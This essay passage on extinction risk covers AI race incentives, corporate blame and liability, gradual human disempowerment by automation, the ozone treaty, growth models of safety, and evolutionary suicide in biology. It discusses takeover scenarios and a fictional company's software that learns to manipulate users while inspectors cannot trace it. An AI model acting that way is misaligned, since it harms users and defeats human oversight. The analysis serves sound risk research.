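Even if it is mostly true that rivals would create the danger anyway, this is a weaker excuse than it sounds. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent if a firm takes part in the race and 9.5 per cent if it withdraws. Rivals would then produce 95 per cent of the danger without it, but the extra half a percentage point, in a world of eight billion people, is still 40 million expected deaths. A firm can answer that it is more careful than its rivals, so withdrawing would raise the risk to 11 per cent. That could be true, but at most one firm can be the most careful, and each has an obvious reason to believe that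 it is the one.

Kemp's work suggests a second answer, that powerful companies also help make the rules under which they compete. A carbon tax would have applied to Exxon's rivals too, so competition alone does not explain why Exxon resisted such measures. OpenAI, Google and Meta likewise opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The opponents had other arguments, including that such rules belonged at national level, and Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after winning changes to it. Still, a company that has lobbied against rules that would have slowed all its competitors cannot easily blame them for its own pace.

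Kemp also denies that climate policy is a trap. Cleaner energy saves so many lives by reducing air pollution that he thinks countries would gain from cutting emissions whatever their neighbours did. If he is right, countries have delayed because particular industries would lose, not because acting first is expensive.

Neither answer works as well between states. American companies can influence American law but cannot set the rules in China, and two governments can be trapped in a race even if each is very powerful. Kemp accepts that climate change is unusual because most of the remedies are worth adopting anyway. Giving up a weapon or an AI system that a rival keeps could put a state at a disadvantage.

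### Fault without intention

Under criminal law, people can be seriously to blame for harm they did not intend. In 1946 Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the murder conviction of a 17-year-old who had put one cartridge in a revolver, held it against his friend's side and pulled the trigger three times. He had not wanted to hurt his friend and did not expect the gun to fire. The Model Penal Code likewise treats a killing as murder if the killer was reckless enough to show extreme indifference to human life.

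Knowledge, one of the code's four kinds of culpability, fits Exxon's position on global warming, because its scientists had told its managers that burning fossil fuels would cause warming. It does not fit Exxon's position on human extinction, which was not in the scientists' forecasts. AI executives who put the chance of human extinction at 10 or 20 per cent are not practically certain of it either. That risk is about the same as one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, or one in six. If they impose it without a good enough reason, they are reckless. An executive who never asked his staff about the danger might only be negligent.

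Whether it is acceptable to impose a risk of death depends largely on the reason. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in six if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to it. AI developers often say that their systems could cure diseases and end poverty, which are serious benefits. But unlike the surgeon's patient, most of the people at risk have not agreed to it and would live for decades without these systems.

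### Many hands

A large organisation may have no one who both knew enough and decided enough to be at fault for what it did. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. Thompson rejected the two easiest solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation equally, and preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and what they knew. He argued that officials are not excused merely because someone else would have done the same.

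Votes can make this problem worse, as they did for the three judges in the contract case. Suppose a company's board will launch a risky product if it decides that the product will pay and that the risk is tolerable. Its three directors disagree:

| | Will it pay? | Is the risk tolerable? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
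| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and acts on what the answers imply, it launches the product even though two of its three directors oppose the launch. After a disaster, Anna can truthfully say that she thought the risk was too high, and Ben that he thought the project was a mistake. Only Clara wanted the launch, and she could not have approved it alone.

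If the directors also vote on a third question, such as whether the launch is legal, the company can end up doing something that all three of them oppose. This happens when each director answers no to a different question, so every question passes by two votes to one. Real companies often divide decisions in a similar way, by asking the finance department about profit and the safety team about risk.

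By Thompson's standard, the directors are not equally to blame. Ben voted that the risk was tolerable, so he has to defend that judgement even though he disliked the project. Anna judged the risk correctly, but she knew how the board combined its votes, and she could have demanded a separate vote on the launch or warned a regulator. Whoever wrote the procedure also bears some responsibility. The company could easily have changed it by having the board vote directly on the launch or by giving every director a veto on safety.

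### How many kinds of harm need intent

Critch and Russell classify the harms that AI could do to society by accountability. They ask whether a single group created the technology, whether it expected a large effect, whether it expected a substantial risk, and whether it meant to harm anyone. The answers lead to six types of harm, and their table lists the degree of fault that would usually go with each.

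| Type of harm | What its creators had in mind | Usual degree of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group was mainly accountable | Hard to assign |
| Bigger than expected | They expected little effect on society | Negligence, or none |
| Worse than expected | They expected a large effect, but little danger | Negligence, or none |
| Willful indifference | They expected harm but wanted profit or influence | Recklessness or knowledge |
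| Criminal weaponization | Criminals meant to cause harm | Purpose |
| State weaponization | A government meant to cause harm | Purpose |

Four of the six types can occur without anyone intending harm. The other two involve intent to harm, but a terrorist or a government at war normally wants to hurt particular people, so even these types don't require anyone to want extinction. Counting the types doesn't measure how likely each one is.

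Kemp's view best fits cases of willful indifference, such as Exxon's. That term seems wrong for an AI executive who worries about extinction but continues the work. His view is least useful when responsibility is widely spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before people intervened and prices recovered. No small group had chosen the crash, but Kemp could still ask who had allowed the programs to trade so fast without better safeguards.

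### Democratic control

Kemp is hopeful because, if a few organisations produce most of the risk, reducing it should be easier than changing the habits of eight billion people. He wants to curb those organisations' political power, and Penguin sums up his book's remedy as learning to "democratically control Goliath". He has suggested that juries of ordinary citizens could oversee powerful companies. Jurors who held no shares in Exxon, for example, would have had little reason to keep quiet about the company's forecasts.

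Some evidence suggests that the public would be more cautious than its leaders. In a 2020 Ipsos survey of 28 countries, 61 per cent of respondents opposed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, which several governments were developing. But people may answer differently when caution costs them money. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by about 59 per cent to 41, and a carbon fee two years later by about 57 per cent to 43. Oil companies paid for most of the roughly $31 million campaign against the fee, which supports Kemp's view, but they had spent far less against the tax, which lost by a wider margin.

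Kemp also finds that more democratic societies tend to be more resilient. Resilience helps once a disaster has begun, but this finding doesn't show that democracies create fewer dangers. The United States was a democracy when it built the first atomic bomb, though it kept the work secret from its voters and nearly all of their representatives.

### Why liability fails

Making companies pay for the harm they cause is a more familiar way to control them. By 2023, dozens of American cities, counties and states had sued ExxonMobil and other oil companies over climate change. These lawsuits are possible because climate change leaves people who can sue and companies that can pay, whereas human extinction would leave neither.

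Liability becomes a weaker deterrent, relative to the possible harm, as that harm grows beyond what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a court could take no more than the company is worth, so the company expects to pay only 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That is a hundredth of the expected damage. After an extinction, nobody could collect damages, so the company would pay less than it would for an ordinary industrial accident.

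Governments sometimes lower the limit on companies' liability further. Insurers in the 1950s would not fully cover nuclear power stations, and companies would not build them without protection from lawsuits. In 1957 the US Congress capped the total payout for a nuclear accident at $560 million, and the government would pay most of it. A study for the government that year had estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, more than 12 times the cap. This is a clear case of powerful organisations changing the rules so that other people carried the risk.

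The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution for AI. When a system causes a small disaster that could easily have been much larger, the court would make its developer pay extra for the larger risk. This would give developers a reason to prevent extinction, even though no court could make them pay after it happened. The proposal works only if small disasters happen first and resemble the large one closely enough for a court to see the connection.

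For the same reason, Critch and Russell favour checks that come before the harm. They compare AI with food and medicines, where companies must meet safety standards without waiting for customers to sue. They also show how such checks could fail, in a story about a fictional company, X-corp, whose software learns to attract users by making them cause one another problems that only X-corp's products can solve. Some employees are worried, and one persuades an outside organisation to inspect the company. The inspectors find no proof of wrongdoing, because nobody can understand how the software makes its decisions and no law requires anyone to understand it.

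## The view that the same processes keep humanity alive

The best counterargument to the Lethal Reality Hypothesis, according to its author, is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay alive. Optimists think this reason has kept humanity alive so far and will continue to as technology becomes more dangerous.

### Survival as a means

Natural selection left people with a strong fear of death. Companies depend on people as staff and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending at about 70 per cent of American GDP and pay for human work at about 60 per cent. These figures overlap because one counts spending and the other counts income. States need taxpayers and soldiers who will obey.

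When something blocks one route to survival, people and institutions usually look for another. In 2020 most governments failed to contain covid-19 by tracing cases, so they closed schools and borders and paid for vaccines, which companies delivered within a year. People and institutions therefore come much closer to aiming at survival than at extinction.

However, individuals, companies and states each aim mainly at their own survival. A state at war needs its own citizens but not the enemy's. Wanting to survive also isn't enough to make people pay for a defence that everyone shares. Suppose such a defence would cost $800 billion, or $100 for each person alive, and would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. If people value their own lives at $5 million, the defence is worth $500 to each of them, five times what it costs. But one person's $100 buys almost none of it, so everyone can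 want the defence and still wait for somebody else to pay. Even the United States, with about 340 million people, would get a benefit worth only $170 billion if it paid the whole $800 billion.

### What a clean record proves

Humanity's survival so far does not show that something protects it, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. If the inhabitants of each of 1,000 planets ran a 50 per cent risk of destroying themselves every century, about 125 planets would still be inhabited after three centuries, and historians on each would find that their people had always survived. This is an extreme case of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a risk only from those who survived it.

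The record may still be some evidence of safety. If there were also 1,000 safe planets, 1,000 of the 1,125 surviving civilisations would live on safe ones, so a historian who didn't know which kind hers was could be 89 per cent confident that it was safe. But if all the planets were of one kind, and she didn't know which, every historian would see a clean record either way. Philosophers disagree about whether the record would then be evidence of anything.

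For natural dangers, researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying other mammals, because humans would still be here to record those extinctions. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based partly on such evidence, that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Nuclear weapons have no comparable record because they have existed for only 81 years. Even if they had carried a 1 in 200 risk of human extinction each year, humanity would have had a 67 per cent chance of surviving until now.

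### Saving the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons provide better evidence, because people found that these gases had a side effect that threatened the whole world, and dealt with it. Ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere breaks the gases apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules, because it is released again after each one. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a world in which production of the gases had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone layer, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. That would have been a disaster for health and farming, though probably not the end of humanity.

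The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975, a year after Molina and Rowland's warning, it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if credible evidence showed a danger to health. It looked for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, because the substitutes would cost several times as much and customers had no reason to pay extra. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so it could afford to lose them.

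In 1985 three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Nobody had predicted such a large loss there. The next year DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Worldwide limits suited DuPont better than purely American ones, under which it would have lost customers to foreign producers.

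Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole. It required richer countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases by 1999 and gave poorer ones an extra ten years. DuPont still resisted going further. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and within ten days the company announced it would stop making the gases. In 1990 governments agreed to end production and set up a fund to help poorer countries with the cost.

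By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's scientific advisers. The advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is slow because the gases stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about two years emissions had dropped back. So the treaty's members seem to aim at a healthy ozone layer, because they tightened the rules when the first version proved too weak and acted again when emissions of the banned gas rose.

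Damage to the ozone layer was easier to stop than most dangers. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion. It therefore had reason to act whatever other countries did, unlike a state deciding whether to give up nuclear weapons that a rival keeps. Makers of the banned gases could also switch to substitutes, whereas AI developers have no harmless substitute because the ability to do a wide range of work is a large part of what makes advanced AI both valuable and dangerous. Anyone with the right instrument can detect the banned gases in the open air, but not hidden warheads or software.

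The ozone layer also thinned slowly enough for people to measure the damage and respond. To prevent an extinction, people have to respond to smaller accidents or act on reasoning alone. Many biologists have done the latter by opposing the creation of mirror life, bacteria built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, which nobody has made yet.

### Growing rich enough to be careful

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect people to become more careful over time. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying, so spending on safety becomes more worthwhile.

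In their model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. People consume a share of it, x, and give up the rest for safety, so their consumption is C = Ax. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to Aᵅxᵝ, and the simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. If people consume everything, doubling technology doubles the risk. If technology instead improves fourfold and people keep their consumption where it was, the share they consume falls from 1 to 1/4, and the risk falls to 4 × 1/16, or a quarter, of its earlier level.

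The benefit people get from consumption is:

u(C) = (C¹⁻ᵞ − 1) / (1 − γ)

The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death has a value of 0, and so does a life with consumption of 1. With γ at 1.5, consumption of 4 has a value of 1, consumption of 16 has a value of 1.5, and the value stays below 2 however high consumption goes. Going from 4 to 16 adds half as much value as going from 1 to 4.

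A planner chooses how much to spend on safety each year, giving less weight to the distant future. While people are poor, she spends nothing on safety, and the risk that humanity destroys itself rises with technology. Later, extra safety becomes worth more than extra consumption, and she spends enough on it that the risk falls even though technology keeps advancing. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In the simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today, peaks in roughly 25 years and eventually declines by 0.4 per cent a year, while consumption still grows by 0.8 per cent. From now on, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never destroying itself. Because today's risk is assumed, the 65 per cent is an illustration rather than a forecast.

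Faster progress makes survival more likely in this model because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping progress would eventually be fatal because the current risk would continue for ever. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

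These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Extra consumption loses its value quickly.** Humanity has a chance of lasting only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and the total grows without limit. Below 1, the risk settles at a constant level. Many economists' estimates are between 1 and 2.
- **Safety spending works well enough.** β has to be larger than α, so that people could reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. If they can't, only giving up consumption altogether would save them.
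- **The danger comes from having a technology.** If it comes from inventing one, stopping is the safest course, and going faster may raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.
- **Somebody chooses the best policy for everyone.** The planner knows the risk, pays for safety whenever it is worth the price, and has no rivals.

The assumption about the planner is the hardest to accept, because it gives the world something like Bostrom's singleton. In the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from the best. They also cite an estimate that the world spent about $100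 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output, though they think this leaves out most of what people give up for safety.

Road deaths in many countries have followed a similar curve, rising as people bought cars and falling once they could afford better roads and hospitals. But a country gets most of the benefit of its own safer roads, while a defence against extinction also benefits other countries. Wealth makes that defence easier to afford but doesn't determine who will pay for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the risk may never fall if countries fail to coordinate, or if people fix the values of a powerful AI system before they discover that growth is dangerous.

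### When nobody needs people

Companies and states look after people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end that need even if no AI system turns against its developers.

The process would start with competition pushing firms to automate work, as in Critch's production web. Wages would fall, and since most people live on their wages, they would have less to spend. Firms would then earn less by making what people want and more by supplying other automated firms.

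Governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies, so they would have less to gain from educating or pleasing their citizens. They would also need fewer human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces refused to storm the parliament building. Automated forces could make refusal and revolution much harder.

Culture would also lose a safeguard. A belief that kills its believers, like that of Heaven's Gate, soon runs out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading such a belief however many people it harmed.

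Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If voters persuaded the government to share out the profits, their income would depend on a state that no longer needed them. People as a whole could lose control even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In the severe one, automated industries outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford food. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. As in Critch's story, extinction would be a side effect, but the process would be harder to correct because governments and public opinion would be failing at the same time as markets. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of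 a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over control and die out as a result. Like his earlier figure, this is a personal judgement.

Their main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxes. These governments tend to give citizens less say and use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries that spend heavily on their citizens. The history of these two countries fits the milder outcome better than the severe one. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

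Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopt them could fall behind others. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Who would still be in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that machines can replace workers without receiving income themselves. If nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. On this argument, the more likely result is that a few people own nearly everything, which could be terrible for everyone else but would not end human control.

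The author also doubts that the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power, because there are only a few dozen of them, truthful AI advisers could warn them, and they would have strong reasons to agree on limits. The author guesses that all humans losing power while AI is under control is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

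Members of Kulveit's team replied that legal ownership may not bring control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it, and investors who lost their property could not go back to work if there were no jobs. Another participant pointed out that English kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and later kings gave up power knowing what might happen if they refused. If people lost power in the same way, they would notice and some would fight.

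Giving everyone a loyal AI assistant might help people keep control, but *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that companies and states would have such assistants too. In its hypothetical example, people now hold 60 per cent of the world's power to act, and companies and states hold 20 per cent each. If AI made individuals twice as powerful and companies and states ten times as powerful, people's share would drop to 23 per cent.

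Later papers disagree about how far the process could go. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that it could begin while people still have their jobs. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in these teams mostly accept what the AI proposes, the teams' work could drift away from what people value. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing unchallenged.

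*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that a slow danger will be easier to understand and correct once it has begun. That was true of ozone depletion, which did not weaken the governments that had to act. But people losing control of their economy would also be losing the wages, strikes and votes they could use to regain it. A slow process would give them more time only if they acted while those still worked.

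### Choosing the future

Humanity could avoid extinction and still face what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Such a future might be good, since his definition depends only on whether anybody chose it.

Assadi admits that modern countries often get away with choices that put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for example, although he considers nuclear power generally safer and thinks the restrictions hold their economies back. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. If growth eventually stops and populations keep rising, people may again have only what they need to live. Technology also now changes too fast for competition to eliminate inefficient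 institutions, but competition would have time to do so if progress slowed.

He identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that nobody wants. Countries could also agree to ban them, perhaps helped by better lie detection or AI systems that reliably enforce the terms. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each country could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

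If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least the chance that none of them happens. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30 per cent chance, strong agreements a 40 per cent chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 40 per cent chance if there is neither. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 79 per cent to bring this minimum below 1 per cent. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence about the distant future, though he doesn't defend any particular figure.

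He warns that trying to stop competition may fail or create other serious risks. Strong defence seems the least oppressive of the three remedies, since it needs no central authority. But it works by letting countries ignore what their neighbours do, and a neighbour's accident with a pathogen might still kill everyone in a country that could repel any army.

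## Can natural selection destroy the population it acts on?

Natural selection produced the fear of death that helps keep people alive. But selection only favours variants that outdo their rivals, and a variant can do that while shrinking the whole population, sometimes to extinction.

### What selection optimises

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce, and treating natural selection itself as an agent that picks the best variants, as people do when they talk about "Mother Nature". He thinks the first approach can be useful as long as the parts of the organism work towards the same end. He is more doubtful about the second, partly because selection does not always make a population better at surviving and reproducing.

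In an imaginary microbe population, normal cells release an enzyme that digests food for all the cells around them, and cheaters save energy by not making it. If p is the share of normal cells, each normal cell leaves 0.5 + 1.5p offspring and each cheater leaves 0.7 + 1.5p. Cheaters always leave 0.2 more, so they spread. A population of only normal cells doubles every generation, because each cell leaves two offspring. Once every cell cheats, each leaves only 0.7, and a million cells would be gone in about 39 generations. This is a simple example of what Rönn calls a "Darwinian demon".

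Evolution is still an optimisation process, because it reliably makes the more successful variants common. But it optimises success relative to rivals, and a variant can be the most successful in a population that is dying out.

### Why extinction cannot be a function

Under Wright's test, a trait's function is an effect that explains why the trait is still there. A trait that wipes out every organism carrying it disappears with them, so extinction can't be the function of a lineage's own traits.

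Natural selection can still favour the death of part of a lineage if the deaths help relatives that carry the same genes. *The Meaning of Death* examines why some single-celled parasites have evolved ways of killing themselves. In principle, even the death of a small local population could benefit related populations nearby, but this would require unusual conditions. The paper warns against assuming that organisms evolve to serve their species, because competition between individuals usually destroys whatever they gain by cooperating.

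### Hamilton's Y chromosome

The best-known model of selection causing extinction, by the British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1967), starts with Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a newborn male can expect more offspring than a newborn female, so parents with a genetic tendency to have sons have more grandchildren. Males then become more common until the advantage disappears.

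Fisher's explanation does not work for genes on the Y chromosome, because fathers pass that chromosome only to their sons. Hamilton imagined a mutation that makes sperm with the Y chromosome always reach the egg first. A male with this "driving" Y has only sons, and all of them carry it. If every male has two children, a normal male has one son on average and a carrier has two, so the ratio of carriers to normal males doubles every generation, from 1:999 to 2:999, then 4:999.

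Only normal males have daughters, so females become scarcer as the mutation spreads. Hamilton assumed that mating is random and that each female has two offspring. Starting with 1,000 males, one of them a carrier, and 1,000 females, those assumptions give:

| Generation | Share of males carrying the mutation | Expected number of females |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3% | 970 |
| 10 | 51% | 412 |
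| 12 | 80% | 67 |
| 14 | 94% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 97% | 0.08 |

In Hamilton's own simulation, the expected number of females also fell below one in the 15th generation. The population looks healthy for the first five generations and then collapses within the next ten. The mutation's spread doesn't slow as females disappear, because carriers keep having twice as many sons as their rivals.

A similar mutation on the X chromosome spreads about a third as fast. It produces extra daughters, so the population can grow at first. In Hamilton's simulation, where a male could fertilise only two females, some females went unmated from generation 27.

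Lyttle (1977), in *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems*, tested the idea on caged fruit flies. He used males whose Y chromosome was joined to another chromosome that carried a driving gene, so they fathered only sons. The populations generally died out within about seven generations because they ran short of females. The method worked less well on wild-type flies that already had genes that suppressed the driver.

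Hamilton had expected suppressors to evolve. When females are scarce, a mutation that silences the driving Y spreads because it lets males have daughters. He suggested that this might explain why Y chromosomes have so few active genes. He also thought that a species whose Y chromosome was likely to mutate into a driving one would not last long, which would make such species hard to find. Driving Y chromosomes could therefore be rare in nature either because species usually overcome them or because the species that failed to do so died out.

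### Bacteria that cheat

*Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium, is a real version of the imaginary microbe. When its cells run out of food, tens of thousands of them gather into a mound, where a small minority become hardy spores and many of the others die. They coordinate this with chemical signals. Some mutants make too little of a signal to form many spores on their own, but in a mixed group they use their neighbours' signals and form more than their share.

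Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed normal cells with one of three cheater strains, which made up 1 per cent of each mixture at the start. They put the mixtures through five cycles, each consisting of growth in a rich broth and then five days of starvation on agar plates (design from the experiment's project page, *MyxoEE-2*).

Some cheaters persisted at high frequencies and barely reduced the total population, while others persisted after a severe crash. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and normal cells survived, and in others the whole population died. Cheating can therefore destroy a population but doesn't always, even when the conditions and the starting share of cheaters are the same.

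Mutation can also rescue a population. One of the cheaters evolved into a new kind of cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. It displaced the original cooperators, and its parent strain could not exploit it. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes another experiment, in which continual exploitation led to a cooperating strain that could suppress cheaters, possibly by releasing a toxin. Such a rescue depends on the right mutation appearing before the population crashes.

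### Bacteria that poison themselves

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, found that a population could kill itself within a day without any cheaters. They grew *Paenibacillus*, another soil bacterium, in a liquid containing 1 per cent glucose. As the cells fed, they released acids that lowered the pH from neutral to about 4, too acidic for them to survive. After 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

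To check that the acid was killing the bacteria, the researchers added a buffer, which resists changes in pH. With enough buffer, the bacteria survived. With an intermediate amount, they survived if there were few of them at the start but died if there were many. They also survived when given less sugar, or moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt. All of these slowed the bacteria's growth and so reduced the amount of acid they produced.

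Ratzke and colleagues then looked for the same effect in other bacteria. From 119 soil strains they picked those that changed the pH most, and they published results for 21 of these. Five of the 21 died with little buffer and survived with more. Because of how the strains were picked, the share among soil bacteria in general could be much lower. The same limit applies to the figure in *Consumed to death*, TheScienceBreaker's popular account of the research, which puts the share at around a quarter of the soil microbes tested.

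The experiment did not show how this behaviour evolved. Ratzke and colleagues suggest that a cell that eats sugar fast gains an advantage over a slower neighbour, even if fast eating eventually kills both. This is plausible, but they did not test it by having fast and slow eaters compete.

### Evolutionary suicide and its limits

Biologists call it *evolutionary suicide* when a population adapts in a way that destroys it. Hamilton's model is an example. The *Paenibacillus* deaths are an example only if earlier competition between cells produced the fast feeding, because the deaths did not require any evolution during the experiment. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models, but few researchers have studied it in living organisms.

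Many of the models involve a tipping point. As a population shrinks, the survivors usually have more food and space, which helps numbers to recover. But animals that need others nearby to find mates or fend off predators do worse when they are scarce, which ecologists call an Allee effect. If evolution lowers their numbers below a certain point, their scarcity makes the numbers fall further. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics* presents a model in which evolution generally makes population sizes steadier but can drive the population extinct when the Allee effect is strong.

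The evidence from whole species is less direct. The palaeontologist David Jablonski lists possible conflicts between individuals and species in *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017). Selection can favour large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals, and biologists have linked each of these to a higher risk of extinction. But raising the risk of extinction is a much weaker effect than ending a species, as Hamilton's Y chromosome would do by itself.

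Living in separate groups is probably the best protection. Hamilton pointed out that if animals mate mainly with their neighbours, a driving Y destroys the population around it, and normal immigrants can then move into the empty space. He also considered insects whose females lay eggs on isolated hosts, where the young mate before the daughters fly off to find new hosts.

Suppose two females settle on each host and have ten offspring each. If one has mated with a carrier and the other with a normal male, they produce ten carrier sons, five normal sons and five daughters. Each daughter has a one in three chance of mating with a normal male, however common carriers are elsewhere. If both females have mated with carriers, they produce no daughters, so the group dies out. Across all possible pairs, the share of females that mate with carriers falls by a third every generation. In a fully mixed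 population, the mutation would keep spreading. With four or more females to a host, the mutation can spread at first, but Hamilton showed that it cannot take over completely if the population is large and the females are fertile enough.

Competition between groups works against a trait that harms its own group, but only if there are enough groups, they stay separate for long enough, and some of them lack the trait. A sealed cage or flask meets none of these conditions, so laboratory extinctions are weak evidence about how often selection drives a species extinct in the wild.

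### A gene drive with a human aim

Hamilton realised that people could use a driving Y against pests, since releasing a few males might exterminate a population. In 2018, Kyros Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London did something similar with *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria. They built a gene drive, a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so a parent with one copy passes it to nearly all its offspring instead of half. The drive disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that females need for normal development. Females with two copies of the drive are sterile and cannot bite, while males remain fertile and keep spreading it.

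The team set up two cages, each with 300 normal female mosquitoes, 150 normal males and 150 males that had one copy of the drive. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito carried the drive, and both populations collapsed because they stopped producing eggs.

The drive spread because it got into more offspring than an ordinary gene would, and like Hamilton's Y chromosome, it had no aim. But the researchers did have an aim, and they planned around an obstacle to it. They expected mutations to block the drive, so they targeted a stretch of DNA that hardly varies between mosquitoes and where most mutations would also damage the gene. Under Bratman's tests, this kind of planning is evidence of an aim. Their further aim was to prevent malaria, so they would have little reason to eliminate the remaining mosquitoes if the disease disappeared.

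### Whether intelligence is a dangerous trait

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that general intelligence may be a trait that helps individuals but endangers their species. Klotz points out that horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have already invented several ways to destroy themselves. Humans took roughly 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks this danger comes from intelligence itself, because the understanding that lets people cure diseases also lets them create new ones. He concludes that artificial general intelligence would carry the same risk even if it shared human values.

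He also cites research that found larger-brained mammals at greater risk of extinction, because large brains lead to longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Other research found that larger-brained birds die less often, so large brains are a good example of a trait that can help individuals while endangering their species. But slow reproduction is not Klotz's main concern, and it hardly threatens a population of eight billion people.

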